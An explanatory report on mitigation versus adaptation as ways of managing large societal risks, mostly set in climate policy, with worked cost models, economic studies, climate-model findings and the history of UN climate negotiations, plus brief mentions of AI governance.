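# Mitigation and adaptation in managing large societal risks, from climate to AI

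## What do mitigation and adaptation mean?

Mitigation and adaptation are the two main ways a society can reduce the harm it expects from a large danger. Mitigation acts on the source of the danger to make it less likely or smaller. Adaptation leaves the source alone and changes what is exposed to the danger, so that it does less damage. The terms come from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions and adaptation includes building sea walls and planting drought-resistant crops. People who work on AI governance have since borrowed them for a dispute over whether to restrict dangerous AI capabilities or prepare society for their spread.

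Road deaths illustrate the difference. A country can mitigate the risk by preventing crashes, for example by policing drunk driving or rebuilding dangerous junctions. It can adapt by accepting that some cars will collide and making those crashes less deadly, with seat belts, air bags and ambulances that arrive quickly. Most rich countries do both. Some measures are hard to classify. A lower speed limit prevents crashes by giving drivers more time to brake, and it also makes the remaining crashes less severe. *Self-Protection and Averting Behavior* (2004), a review of what people will give up for safety, covers highway speeds alongside protective equipment and the crashworthiness of cars. It treats safety as something people seek more of as long as the gain is worth the money, time and annoyance.

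### The parts of a risk

Researchers usually break a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the dangerous event, exposure is what lies in its path, and vulnerability is how easily those things are harmed. A flood in an empty valley is a hazard without exposure. A concrete house and a mud-brick house on the same riverbank have the same exposure but very different vulnerability. The wording varies by field, but these meanings agree with *Annex I*, a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. When an extreme event causes a series of secondary failures (the power fails, then the water pumps, then the hospital), the IPCC associates the damage more with vulnerability than with the size of the original hazard.

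The usual way to put a number on a risk is the expected loss, which is the probability of the event times the severity of the loss if it happens:

expected loss = p × L

A hypothetical riverside town has 1,000 houses worth $200,000 each, or $200 million in total. Each year there is a 10% chance of a serious flood that reaches the houses and destroys half their value. The severity is then $100 million, and the expected loss is 0.10 × $100 million, or $10 million a year. If the town builds a barrier that keeps out half of these floods, the probability falls to 5% and the expected loss to $5 million. If the owners instead refit their houses with waterproof materials, so that a flood destroys only a quarter of their value, the probability stays at 10%, but the severity falls to $50 million and the expected loss is again $5 million. With both measures, the expected loss is 0.05 × $50 million,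 or $2.5 million. The refit saves $5 million a year without the barrier but only $2.5 million with it, so the town needs to consider the two measures together when deciding how much to spend on each.

The $2.5 million is residual risk, the risk that remains after preventive measures are in place. Official definitions differ on which measures to count. The IPCC counts both mitigation and adaptation. *Residual risk* (2017), an entry in the disaster terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines it as the risk that remains "in unmanaged form" even when effective measures exist, and for which a society must maintain emergency and recovery services. A total like $2.5 million can hide how risk is distributed. The IPCC warns that adaptation can shift risk, lowering it for some people and raising it for others.

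### Lowering the chance or lowering the damage

Economists' names for the town's two options come from Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, while self-insurance lowers the size of the loss if it happens. The "self" distinguishes these from buying a policy from an insurance company. Self-insurance still works like a policy, because an owner who pays for waterproof walls has a little less money in a dry year but loses much less in a wet one.

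People who can limit a loss themselves have less need for an insurer, so self-insurance and bought insurance tend to replace each other. Self-protection can either replace bought insurance or increase with it. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, attribute this largely to whether insurers monitor their customers' precautions and reward them with lower premiums. If insurers do, having a policy can encourage people to take more care.

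Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, divides measures against cyberattacks and floods into self-protection and self-insurance. For cyberattacks, self-protection includes firewalls, access controls and training staff to spot fraudulent emails, while self-insurance includes backups and plans for keeping the business running. For floods, self-protection includes barriers, better drainage and sealed doors, while self-insurance includes raising electrical equipment, using waterproof materials and moving valuables. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply the same division at the scale of a whole country, to what governments do for national security.

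Chong then models this division. A loss is either zero or a fixed amount. Before knowing whether the loss will occur, the person at risk chooses how much to reduce its probability and how much to reduce its size, and pays for both. The probability and size each have a minimum above zero, so some risk remains however much the person spends.

The two routes leave the town with different risks even when the expected loss is the same. The barrier alone makes floods rarer but each one still costs $100 million, while the refit alone cuts the cost of each flood to $50 million without changing how often they come. The standard deviation of the yearly loss, a measure of how widely it varies around its average, falls from $30 million to about $22 million with the barrier and to $15 million with the refit. More generally, Ehrlich and Yin note that when the two kinds of spending cut the expected loss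 equally, self-insurance cuts the variation more, so people who dislike risk will value it more. Expected loss doesn't capture this difference. It is the same for a 10% chance of losing $100 million as for a certain loss of $10 million, though few towns would regard the two as equivalent.

The line between reducing the chance of a loss and reducing its size is often unclear. Ehrlich and Yin list monitoring one's health to catch serious illness early as self-insurance and annual checkups as self-protection, though a checkup is surely one way of monitoring one's health. They acknowledge that some preventive measures lower both the probability and the severity of illness. Lee (1998), in *Risk Aversion and Self-Insurance-cum-Protection*, observes that many real precautions do both, and calls the combination "self-insurance-cum-protection". *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) drops the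 distinction. It argues that the split is intuitive when a loss has one probability and one size, but that modeling the whole range of possible losses directly can be better, since safety measures often change sizes and probabilities together. It then uses "self-protection" for all of these measures, so the term now has two technical meanings.

Whether a measure lowers the probability or the severity of a loss also depends on what one counts as the loss. A seat belt lowers the severity of the loss if the loss is a crash, but lowers its probability if the loss is a death.

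### Acting at the source or in the path

Climate policy divides measures by where they act on a chain of causes. People burn coal and oil, carbon dioxide builds up, the planet warms, storms drop more rain, a river rises, water enters houses, and the owners repair the damage or fail to. Mitigation, as the IPCC defines it, acts at the start of this chain. It is human action to reduce greenhouse gas emissions or to enhance the "sinks", such as forests, that take those gases out of the air. Adaptation is adjustment to the actual or expected climate and its effects. The IPCC also counts taking advantage of a changed climate as adaptation, such as planting a vineyard further north, but this report considers only adaptation that reduces harm.

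Mitigation and adaptation do not correspond to self-protection and self-insurance. Cutting emissions lowers the probability of some disasters, but it also reduces the warming itself, and with it the damage from heat and rising seas that will happen to some extent anyway. So mitigation lowers both the chance and the size of losses. Much adaptation also lowers the chance of a loss. The flood barrier in Chong's list is self-protection because it makes a flooded house less likely, but in climate policy it counts as adaptation because it does nothing about emissions. Similarly, a company that installs a firewall takes the existence of attackers as given, which makes the firewall adaptation, even though it lowers the probability that an attack succeeds.

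The rest of this report uses the distinction from climate policy, extended from greenhouse gases to any danger. Mitigation means acting on the source of a danger to make it less likely or smaller. Adaptation means changing what is exposed to the danger so that it does less damage, taking the source as given. In road safety, stopping people from driving drunk is mitigation and wearing a seat belt is adaptation, regardless of how each affects the probability of a death.

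One reason for using the climate division is that it separates measures by who has to act and who benefits. Keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere reduces warming for everyone, including people who did nothing, but a country that goes on emitting can undo another's efforts. A flood barrier protects the town behind it, and the town can build it without anyone else's agreement. The two kinds of measure therefore raise different political problems, even when they reduce the expected loss by the same amount. The climate division also fits what people argue about, since few disputes over climate or AI are about whether to reduce a probability or a severity, and many are about whether to stop something at its origin or learn to live with it. Probability and severity are still better for calculation, and this report uses them for that.

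This choice requires someone to say what the source is. For a climate negotiator it is emissions. For the mayor of the riverside town it may be the river, and an upstream reservoir that holds back the water would then look like action at the source. The same question arises with solar radiation modification, a set of proposals to cool the planet mainly by reflecting sunlight away. The IPCC describes it as unrelated to greenhouse gas mitigation, although its purpose is to limit global warming. That exclusion is right if the source of the danger is the gas, but if the source is the warming, reflecting sunlight is mitigation as plainly as closing a coal plant. No definition settles this in general. The practical remedy is to name the source of each danger, including those from AI, before sorting the measures against it.

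A single project can also count as both mitigation and adaptation, because the terms describe what a measure does. Coastal mangroves store carbon, which is mitigation, and weaken storm waves, which is adaptation.

### Other meanings of "mitigation"

In disaster management, "mitigation" normally means what this report calls adaptation. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017) defines it as lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, mentions hazard-resistant construction as a means, and warns that climate policy uses the word differently. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA's) *Definition of Mitigation* also refers to lessening the impact of disasters, and its examples include storm shutters, raised houses and relocated buildings.

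This habit probably arose because people who manage natural hazards can seldom act on the source of the risk, so they have little need for a separate word for doing so. Nobody can make an earthquake smaller, for example. *Disaster Risk Reduction in an Unstable World*, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, makes the general point that people cannot reduce the severity of natural hazards, so the main opportunity is to reduce vulnerability and exposure.

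The word "prevention" doesn't settle the terminology either, because in disaster management it describes how complete the protection is. UNDRR's *Prevention* applies the term to measures intended to avoid harm altogether, such as embankments that eliminate flood risk, bans on settlement in high-risk zones, and vaccination. An embankment that stopped every flood would be prevention, and a lower one that stopped most floods would be mitigation. Both are adaptation in the sense used in this report.

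Climate scientists also use "mitigation" in a second, broader sense. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Hazard Impact) Mitigation* reproduces an entry from the IPCC's 2022 glossary in which mitigation covers any action that reduces hazard, exposure or vulnerability, which includes almost every way of managing a risk. Chong uses the word just as broadly, writing of "pre-mitigation risk" for the risk before either self-protection or self-insurance.

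| Field | What "mitigation" means there | Example | Name used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy (IPCC) | Reducing emissions or enhancing sinks | Closing a coal plant | Mitigation |
| Disaster management (UNDRR, FEMA) | Reducing the damage from an event, usually in advance | Raising a house above flood level | Mostly adaptation |
| Risk economics (Chong) | Any reduction in the probability or size of a loss | A firewall or a backup | Either |
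| Pandemic policy | Slowing the spread of an infection, as opposed to stopping it | Limits on gatherings to lower the peak | Mitigation, as stopping it would be |
| AI companies | Safeguards on a model | Training it to refuse dangerous requests | Mostly mitigation |

The pandemic row is the most likely to mislead, because "mitigation" there means the less ambitious of two policies that both act on transmission. Someone who rejects it may be asking for stricter measures at the source. In the AI row, the word covers whatever a company does to make its model safer to release. That is narrower than the definition used here, which would also include a law against building the model at all.

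### Before the damage, after it, and resilience

Proactive adaptation anticipates a harm, while reactive adaptation responds to one that has already begun. For example, the riverside town could refit its houses before any flood, or do so while cleaning up after one.

If the town refits only after the first flood, that flood does $100 million of damage instead of $50 million, and every later flood costs the same as it would have anyway. Waiting therefore costs the town a single extra $50 million, whenever the flood comes. At a 10% yearly chance of flooding, the average wait is ten years. In return, the town keeps its money for those years and learns which houses the water reaches. For some towns that would be a reasonable bargain, but only if they can survive and pay for the first flood. Waiting is therefore not an option for a harm that would leave nobody able to rebuild.

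Much useful work falls between the two, because people have to prepare to react well. An early warning system is bought in advance, but it saves lives only if people act on the warning. Chong counts preparing repair capacity before a flood as self-insurance for the same reason, because the repairs come afterwards but the contracts, spare parts and trained people have to exist beforehand. The emergency services that UNDRR wants societies to maintain against residual risk are another example.

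Resilience here means the capacity to adapt to, withstand and recover from harm, whereas adaptation is something people do. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, from the United Nations disaster office, defines resilience similarly, adding that recovery should be timely and efficient. A barrier built to the height of the last flood is adaptation to floods of that height, but it does nothing for the town in an epidemic. Savings, spare hospital beds and a competent local government help in either case, and also against dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A society can therefore adapt a great deal to particular hazards without becoming very resilient.

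Resilience can conflict with adaptation. The IPCC describes resilience as coping with a shock in ways that keep a system's essential function, identity and structure, and calls it a positive attribute when it preserves the capacity to adapt, learn or transform. That condition matters because a bad arrangement can also be resilient. A village that rebuilds on the same eroding shore after every storm is resilient in the sense that it recovers. Moving it inland would be what the IPCC calls transformational adaptation, which changes the fundamental attributes of a place or society. The villagers might reasonably feel that it was no longer the same village.

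## How should effort be divided between the two?

The riverside town's waterproofing saved $5 million a year on its own but only $2.5 million once the barrier was built. Mitigation and adaptation reduce each other's value in the same way, so a society that sets the two budgets separately will probably get both wrong.

### A worked model

Suppose a danger will cause a loss of 100 if nobody does anything about it. Spending *m* on mitigation divides the loss by 1 + *m*, and spending *a* on adaptation divides what remains by 1 + *a*. The first unit of money spent on either one halves the loss, the second brings it down to a third, and each further unit achieves less than the one before. Society bears the remaining loss and also pays for the measures, so

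total cost = 100 / ((1 + m)(1 + a)) + m + a

The numbers are arbitrary. They show the structure of the problem and estimate nothing about the climate or any other real danger.

With mitigation alone, the first unit costs 1 and cuts the loss from 100 to 50. The ninth cuts it from 11.1 to 10, saving slightly more than it costs. The tenth would save only 0.9, so society should stop at nine, spending 9 and suffering a loss of 10, for a total of 19. In calculus terms, the best *m* solves 100/(1 + m)² = 1, where the last bit of spending saves exactly what it costs.

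If society is already spending 9 on mitigation, the first unit of adaptation would halve the remaining loss from 10 to 5, while the ninth unit of mitigation saved only about 1. Society should therefore shift money from mitigation to adaptation until the last unit of each saves the same amount. Because the two work equally well in this model, that happens when *m* = *a*. The condition becomes 100/(1 + m)³ = 1, which gives *m* = *a* = 3.64, a remaining loss of 4.64 and a total cost of 11.9. Society spends less than before (7.28 instead of 9) and suffers less than half the damage, because the early units of each measure reduce the loss more than the later ones.

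This version assumes that mitigation can reduce the whole loss. Often, though, some of the harm is committed, meaning that nothing done at the source can now prevent it. The standard example is warming from gases already in the air. If 30 of the 100 is committed, mitigation can shrink only the other 70, so it multiplies the loss by 0.3 + 0.7/(1 + m) instead of 1/(1 + m).

Mitigation alone now does badly. The best level of spending, 7.4, reduces the avoidable loss from 70 to 8.4 but leaves the committed 30 untouched, so spending and remaining loss total 45.7. Adaptation alone still gives a total of 19.0, because it doesn't change the source and reduces committed and avoidable harm alike. With both, the best mix is about 2.11 of mitigation and 6.25 of adaptation. Mitigation lowers the loss from 100 to 52.5, adaptation divides that by 7.25, and the total comes to 15.6.

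| Policy | Total cost if nothing is committed | Total cost if 30% is committed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Mitigation alone | 19.0 (m = 9) | 45.7 (m = 7.4) |
| Adaptation alone | 19.0 (a = 9) | 19.0 (a = 9) |
| Both | 11.9 (m = a = 3.64) | 15.6 (m = 2.1, a = 6.2) |

So committed harm shifts the budget towards adaptation, but in this model the best mix still includes some mitigation unless more than 90% of the harm is committed.

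### Complements or substitutes?

People who favour using both mitigation and adaptation often call them complementary, a word that has caused much confusion. Pierre Crosson and Norman Rosenberg wrote in *Adapting to Climate Change* (Resources, 1991) that the two policies are "simultaneously complements and substitutes". They meant that governments should pursue both, but that money spent on one is not available for the other.

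*Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013) separates the everyday meaning of "complementary" from the technical one. In everyday speech, calling mitigation and adaptation complementary means that it is usually best to use both, and that a worse danger calls for more of both. Simple economics supports this. If the initial loss in the worked model doubles to 200, the best spending on each measure rises from 3.64 to 4.85.

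Economists apply a different test. Two measures are complements, like printers and ink, if making one cheaper leads people to want more of the other, and substitutes, like butter and margarine, if it leads them to want less. In the worked model, halving the price of adaptation lowers the best spending on mitigation from 3.64 to 2.68, so the two are substitutes. The first unit of mitigation saves 50 with no adaptation in place, but only 10.8 with 3.64 of adaptation, because the loss is already down to 21.5. Ingham and colleagues found that mitigation and adaptation are generally substitutes in this sense across a range of models.

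The cheapest policy can therefore use both mitigation and adaptation even though each makes the other less valuable. This explains some of the apparent disagreement in the literature. *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2013) concluded that the two are "complements rather than substitutes". The abstract of the journal version, also from 2013, gives as the reason that a policy combining them costs less than mitigation alone. That is also true in the worked model, where they are substitutes.

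Ingham and colleagues did find one special case in which mitigation and adaptation are true complements, where the cost of adapting depends on how much mitigation has been done. Sea walls could be an example. If a small rise in sea level only requires raising an existing embankment, while a large one requires new foundations along the whole coast, then cutting emissions makes the wall cheaper and may make it worth building when it otherwise wouldn't be.

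Ehrlich and Becker found a similar exception for insurance in 1972. Under their rule for self-protection, explained on the blog Healthcare Economist, a person should keep spending to lower the probability of a loss until the marginal gain equals the marginal cost. For someone who cares only about average losses, the gain from one more dollar is the fall in probability times the size of the loss, so anything that shrinks the loss, including an insurance payout, should weaken the reason to prevent it. But when insurers reward precautions with lower premiums, prevention makes insurance cheaper, much as cutting emissions makes the sea wall cheaper. Insurance and self-protection can then increase together, a result that Courbage's *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (2001) calls surprising. Ehrlich and Yin, quoted in The Incidental Economist's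 *How many self insure?*, think such rewards are "rather unlikely" in typical health insurance, where premiums reflect the whole community's costs.

Ehrlich and Becker also noticed that a dislike of risk gives people less reason to self-protect than one might expect. A town that pays for a flood barrier and floods anyway has both the damage and the bill, so it is worse off than if it had never built the barrier. Self-insurance doesn't have this problem, because it helps in exactly the years when the loss occurs.

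Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, applied this theory to climate policy. They treat climate risk as "endogenous", meaning that people's choices partly determine it, and argue that governments that understood the links between the two strategies could reduce more risk while spending less. The IPCC's *Adaptation and Mitigation Costs and the Linkages between Them*, part of its 2001 assessment, draws on their work to warn that estimating the cost of each strategy separately can bias both estimates.

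The IPCC distinguishes two ways in which adaptation can change what a country spends on mitigation. The country may choose to mitigate less while the cost of avoiding each tonne of emissions stays the same, as in the worked model. Or adaptation may change that cost. Flood defences, for instance, affect how people use land and what it costs, which makes some mitigation projects cheaper or more expensive. Air conditioning protects people from heat but adds to emissions wherever fossil fuels supply the power. *Power Couple?* (2026) models a newer version of the same problem, in which people use AI to adapt. Worsening climate damage then increases demand for computing, which raises emissions unless the additional electricity is carbon-free. The size of such effects can't be determined from theory.

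Kane and Shogren also considered what happens when the climate becomes more variable. Farmers will adapt more, for example by switching to crops that tolerate both drought and flood. According to the IPCC, how much they adapt depends partly on whether the added risk makes mitigation, such as storing carbon in soil, more or less productive. More variable weather therefore doesn't necessarily increase both adaptation and mitigation.

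### What climate models find

To get estimates, economists use integrated assessment models, which link a model of the economy to a model of the climate. One of the best known is DICE, developed by William Nordhaus. Its damage figures were based on the assumption that people would adapt optimally, and users of the model could not change the level of adaptation. *AD-DICE* (De Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) made that level something users could choose. It separates the gross damage if nobody adapts, the share of it that adaptation removes, and the cost of removing that share.

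The cost of adaptation rises steeply with the share of damage avoided. In the model's fitted formula, avoiding the first 15% of damage costs about 0.01% of world output, and avoiding a third costs about 0.2%. Avoiding all of it would cost 11.5% of output, while the gross damage at 2.3°C of warming is only about 1.9%, so full adaptation is never worth its cost in the model. The optimal amount of adaptation avoids between 9% and 45% of gross damage over the two centuries modelled, with an average of 33%.

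The 33% figure partly reflects an assumption. When fitting their curve, de Bruin and colleagues required adaptation to remove between 30% and 80% of the damage when carbon dioxide has doubled, a range taken from earlier studies. Their fitted curve gives about 30% for that level of carbon dioxide, the bottom of the range. The earlier estimates varied widely. In 1993, Hope and colleagues estimated that an aggressive adaptation programme would cost 0.5 trillion euros and avoid 17.5 trillion euros of damage, figures that de Bruin and colleagues reject as unrealistic.

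De Bruin and colleagues then compared four policies. Using both measures gave the highest welfare, followed by adaptation alone, mitigation alone and neither. They caution that adaptation alone and mitigation alone might swap places under more fundamental changes to the model. As in the worked model, each measure lowered the benefits of the other over the long run. Using both was still best, they explain, because the cost of each measure climbs steeply as a society does more of it, and this effect outweighs the interaction between the two.

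Adaptation provides most of the reduction in climate costs until 2100, and mitigation provides most of it afterwards. (In the paper's comparison of net benefits, the crossover comes later, around 2140.) The optimal policy still starts spending on mitigation immediately, because the carbon cycle and the climate respond so slowly that few of the benefits arrive in the first 60 years.

Later work with other versions of the model also found this delay. *Optimal climate policy with fat-tailed uncertainty* (De Bruin and Krishnamurthy, 2021) updated AD-DICE and divided gross damage by one plus the amount of adaptation, the same form as in the worked model. It then raised spending on one measure at a time to 7% of world output for the decade from 2025 to 2035. Reactive adaptation, such as mosquito nets and air conditioning, reduced damage only in that decade. Proactive adaptation, such as sea walls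 and research into new crops, helped most in the following decade and kept helping until about 2100. The benefits of mitigation built up slowly and peaked around 2150.

Bosello and colleagues used a different model, AD-WITCH, with a target for stabilising greenhouse gases. Their optimal plan invests in mitigation early and spends heavily on adaptation a few decades later. AD-DICE puts adaptation first, mostly because its finding concerns when the benefits arrive rather than when the money is spent. Both teams would begin mitigating immediately. Bosello and colleagues conclude that being able to adapt makes mitigation cheaper but does not justify postponing it.

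All of these plans assume that governments and individuals adapt by the right amount. De Bruin and Dellink (2009) relaxed this assumption in *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* and found that substantial over-investment in adaptation can be especially harmful, because its cost rises so steeply. Klein, Watkiss and colleagues (2012) argue in *Can '1°C of climate change adaptation' replace '1°C of mitigation'?* that the models don't properly account for adaptation at all, and that it is unrealistic to expect adaptation to make up for a lack of mitigation. Their first criticism seems fair, since the 33% depends so heavily on calibration. The models are better evidence for the order of events, which follows from the physics of a slow climate, than for any particular split of the budget.

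### Who pays and who benefits

The worked model has a single decision-maker who pays every cost and suffers every loss, but no such decision-maker exists for the climate. The IPCC (2007) described the benefits of mitigation as global and those of adaptation as largely local to regional. Economists would call emission cuts a global public good because everyone benefits from them, whether or not they paid.

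Extending the model to ten identical countries shows how much this matters. They share the loss of 100, so each stands to lose 10. Mitigation by any one country reduces the loss in all ten, while adaptation protects only the country that buys it. Protecting one country costs a tenth as much as protecting all ten. If the countries act together, the best division of effort is the same as before, and their combined cost is 11.9.

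If each country looks after itself, they all adapt, spending 9 in total to reduce their combined loss from 100 to 10, or 1 per country. One more unit of spending, this time on mitigation, would halve the remaining loss everywhere and save the world 5. But the country that spent it would save only 0.5, so no country pays for mitigation. The combined cost is therefore 19, which is 7.1 more than necessary, even though each country has made the best choice available to it.

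The asymmetry has exceptions in both directions. Policing drunk drivers is mitigation, and nearly all of the benefit stays in the district that pays for it. Some adaptation is a public good within a country. De Bruin and colleagues doubt that markets alone would supply enough of the right adaptation, since the public knows too little about the coming changes and some projects are too big for private buyers. Still, people will adapt to some extent whatever their government decides. The IPCC warned in its 2001 assessment that a government that ignores this when setting mitigation policy is likely to spend more than it needs to, without reducing risk any further.

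The model also adds all losses together, so a loss of 1 counts the same whether it falls on a wealthy port or a subsistence farmer. Crosson and Rosenberg saw no reason to expect worse climatic changes in developing countries as a group, but pointed out that these countries have a smaller margin of survival and that some lack the institutions and research capacity to adapt.

### Delay, uncertainty and irreversible loss

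In the worked model, the spending and the savings happen at the same time. When the benefits of mitigation arrive decades later, the best mix depends on the discount rate, which is how much less people value a benefit for each year it is delayed. At a constant 3%, avoiding a loss of 100 in fifty years is worth about 23 today. At 1.5% it is worth 48, and at 4.5% only 11. De Bruin and colleagues ran their model with these three starting rates and found that higher rates favour adaptation over mitigation, while lower rates do the opposite. They add that policymakers who look only at the near future may invest too much in adaptation and too little in mitigation, leaving later generations with the damage. Much of the disagreement about the right mix is therefore about how much weight to give those generations, which modelling can't settle.

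Uncertainty complicates the choice because people learn more over time. Suppose the loss in the worked model will be either 20 or 180, with equal chances, so the average is still 100. If society has to choose everything in advance and cares only about the average cost, the best choice stays the same. If it must mitigate now but can adapt after learning which loss it faces, the best mitigation spending falls from 3.64 to 3.31. Adaptation then costs 1.2 in the mild case and 5.5 in the severe one. The average total cost drops from 11.9 to 10.9 because society can wait to choose how much to adapt until it knows the loss.

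That advantage depends on being able to adapt quickly. In *Efficient Adaptation to Climate Change*, Mendelsohn (2000) separates adaptations that people can make after the climate has changed from those that require a forecast. A farmer can switch crops after a few bad years, but a city that starts building its sea wall after the sea has risen has already suffered some of the damage. In *Prevention and Precaution*, a survey of the economic literature, Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025) use "precaution" only for steps people take when their information is limited but may become more complete over time.

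Whether uncertainty justifies more mitigation or less depends on what is hard to undo. A power plant is expensive to build and hard to convert to another use, which is a reason to wait for better information. Glanemann analysed mitigation and adaptation as options that a policymaker can use now or hold for later, and found that the tension between uncertainty and irreversible investment makes it harder to pursue both at once. But carbon dioxide is also hard to remove from the air, which favours acting sooner. Bauer, Mcisaac and Hallegatte (2024), in *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies*, considered a world that learns only late in the century how much carbon it can still emit. Because it is very expensive for industries to change their equipment quickly, the cheapest strategy was to invest more aggressively in cutting emissions.

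De Bruin and Krishnamurthy also found that uncertainty raises the optimal levels of both mitigation and adaptation. They let eight parameters vary, several with a real chance of extreme values, and looked for the policy that did best on average across many possible worlds. Uncertainty about the damage from warming and about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide mattered most. They note that earlier analytical work found that uncertainty increases adaptation but reduces mitigation, so whether it raises or lowers optimal mitigation remains in dispute.

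The worked model also assumes that enough money can shrink any loss, which is false for some harms, and that each loss happens once and then ends. A loss that crosses a threshold can continue for centuries. De Bruin and colleagues acknowledged that they left this possibility out of AD-DICE. They wrote that if emissions set off the collapse of the Greenland or West Antarctic ice sheet, adaptation may be the only option left. Mitigation could have prevented that loss only before the collapse began, when the averages in a model like theirs would have shown little sign of it.

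## Why did climate policy come to need both?

The case for using both mitigation and adaptation looks obvious in an economic model, but it took about two decades to gain acceptance in climate politics. In the early 1990s many campaigners saw adaptation as a kind of surrender. Al Gore, then a US senator, called it a "kind of laziness" in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*. That year, countries agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which they still negotiate. Under the Convention, members were supposed to plan for adaptation, and rich countries were supposed to help the most vulnerable ones pay for it. But the treaty's stated objective was to stabilise the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, and for years most of the diplomacy was about that.

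Campaigners feared that governments would use adaptation as an excuse not to cut emissions. In *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a commentary in *Nature*, Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) quoted a comparison between this fear and religious conservatives' objection that sex education encourages sex. They argued that the taboo could not last. Emission cuts would take decades to make a visible difference to the climate. Meanwhile, people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as building on exposed coasts. Developing countries, which expected to suffer most, had been asking for more attention to adaptation since at least the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

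Gore came to support adaptation the following year. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) quotes him telling *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. The magazine wrote that environmentalists used to see adaptation as similar to putting out a fire on the Titanic, which is worth doing but less urgent than changing course.

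Negotiators had begun to act on adaptation earlier. Between 2001 and 2004, they set up an Adaptation Fund under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emission targets for rich countries, according to Green European Journal's *What Adaptation Reveals About Global Climate Governance*. Mayer (2018), in *Enhanced Attention on Adaptation*, notes that the Bali Plan of Action of 2007 treated mitigation and adaptation equally. In Cancun in 2010, countries declared that adaptation "must be addressed with the same priority as mitigation". The UNFCCC's *Cancun adaptation framework* then listed work for governments, including early warning systems, risk assessment and strategies for reducing disasters. By 2013, negotiators were also discussing losses that neither approach would prevent. That year in Warsaw they created a mechanism that Roberts and Huq, in *Coming full circle*, describe as recognition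 that such losses exist.

Article 7 of the 2015 Paris Agreement set a global goal for adaptation, which is to enhance adaptive capacity, strengthen resilience and reduce vulnerability. Unlike the agreement's temperature limits, this goal has no number. The article also calls for each country to plan for adaptation, and it recognizes that more mitigation can reduce the need for adaptation.

### How much warming is already unavoidable?

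One reason for the change of mind was a "growing realization", in the words of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), that some climate change in the coming decades was inevitable. But "inevitable" can mean either that avoiding something is physically impossible or only that governments probably won't avoid it.

Stopping emissions would not bring back the old climate. Much of the extra carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the roughly 1.4°C of warming that people have already caused will last about as long unless someone removes the gas. But little further warming would follow. Oceans and forests would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, so its concentration would fall, and the resulting cooling would roughly cancel the delayed warming from oceans that are slow to heat up. The common claim that a good deal more warming is "in the pipeline" whatever anyone does is mostly a misunderstanding.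 It comes from older estimates that assumed constant greenhouse gas concentrations, which would require people to keep emitting to replace the carbon dioxide that oceans and forests absorb.

In *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (2020), MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues used 18 climate models to simulate how temperature changes after carbon dioxide emissions stop. Fifty years after emissions stopped, the average further change was −0.07°C, with individual models ranging from −0.36°C to +0.29°C.

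Sea-level rise is different, because ice sheets and the deep ocean take centuries or millennia to respond fully to warming. The IPCC's 2021 assessment projected that the sea will rise by two to three metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, and by two to six metres if it stops at 2°C. So the physically committed harm is mainly the continuing damage from today's temperature and the slow rise of the sea.

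The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) uses "unavoidable" more loosely. Its *Emissions Gap Report* (2026) describes a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the Paris Agreement, as now "imminent and unavoidable". In the report's most ambitious remaining scenario, countries start cutting emissions steeply from 2025 and have a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C. That peak depends on assumptions about how quickly societies can cut emissions, so it is not a purely physical limit. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives the report's projections for governments' pledges and current policies.

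| Warming above pre-industrial level | What it assumes | Main obstacle to doing better |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.4°C | All carbon dioxide emissions stop now | Physics |
| Peak of 1.7–1.8°C | The fastest cuts that UNEP's scenarios treat as feasible | The speed at which economies can change |
| 2.6°C by 2100 | Countries fulfil their current pledges | Politics |
| 2.8°C by 2100 | Countries continue their current policies | Politics |

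Someone designing a sea wall has to consider the whole table, but only the first row is committed harm as defined here, and even that is not quite permanent. UNEP's scenario would have about an even chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 by removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. That is about eight years of emissions at the current rate, and UNEP doubts whether anyone can remove so much.

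### The shortfall in emission cuts

The gap between the second and third rows of the table is the clearest argument for adaptation. UNEP's most ambitious scenario requires the world to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. If every country kept its pledges, emissions would fall by 11–15%, at most a third of the required cut, and current policies would fall short of the pledged cuts.

Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. This is roughly what one would expect, because mitigation is a global public good. Every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

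Mitigation has made progress. UNEP reports that solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago, and that climate policies reduce emissions. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and have grown by 0.8% a year since. Adaptation is still needed because there is now little doubt that mitigation will be late and incomplete.

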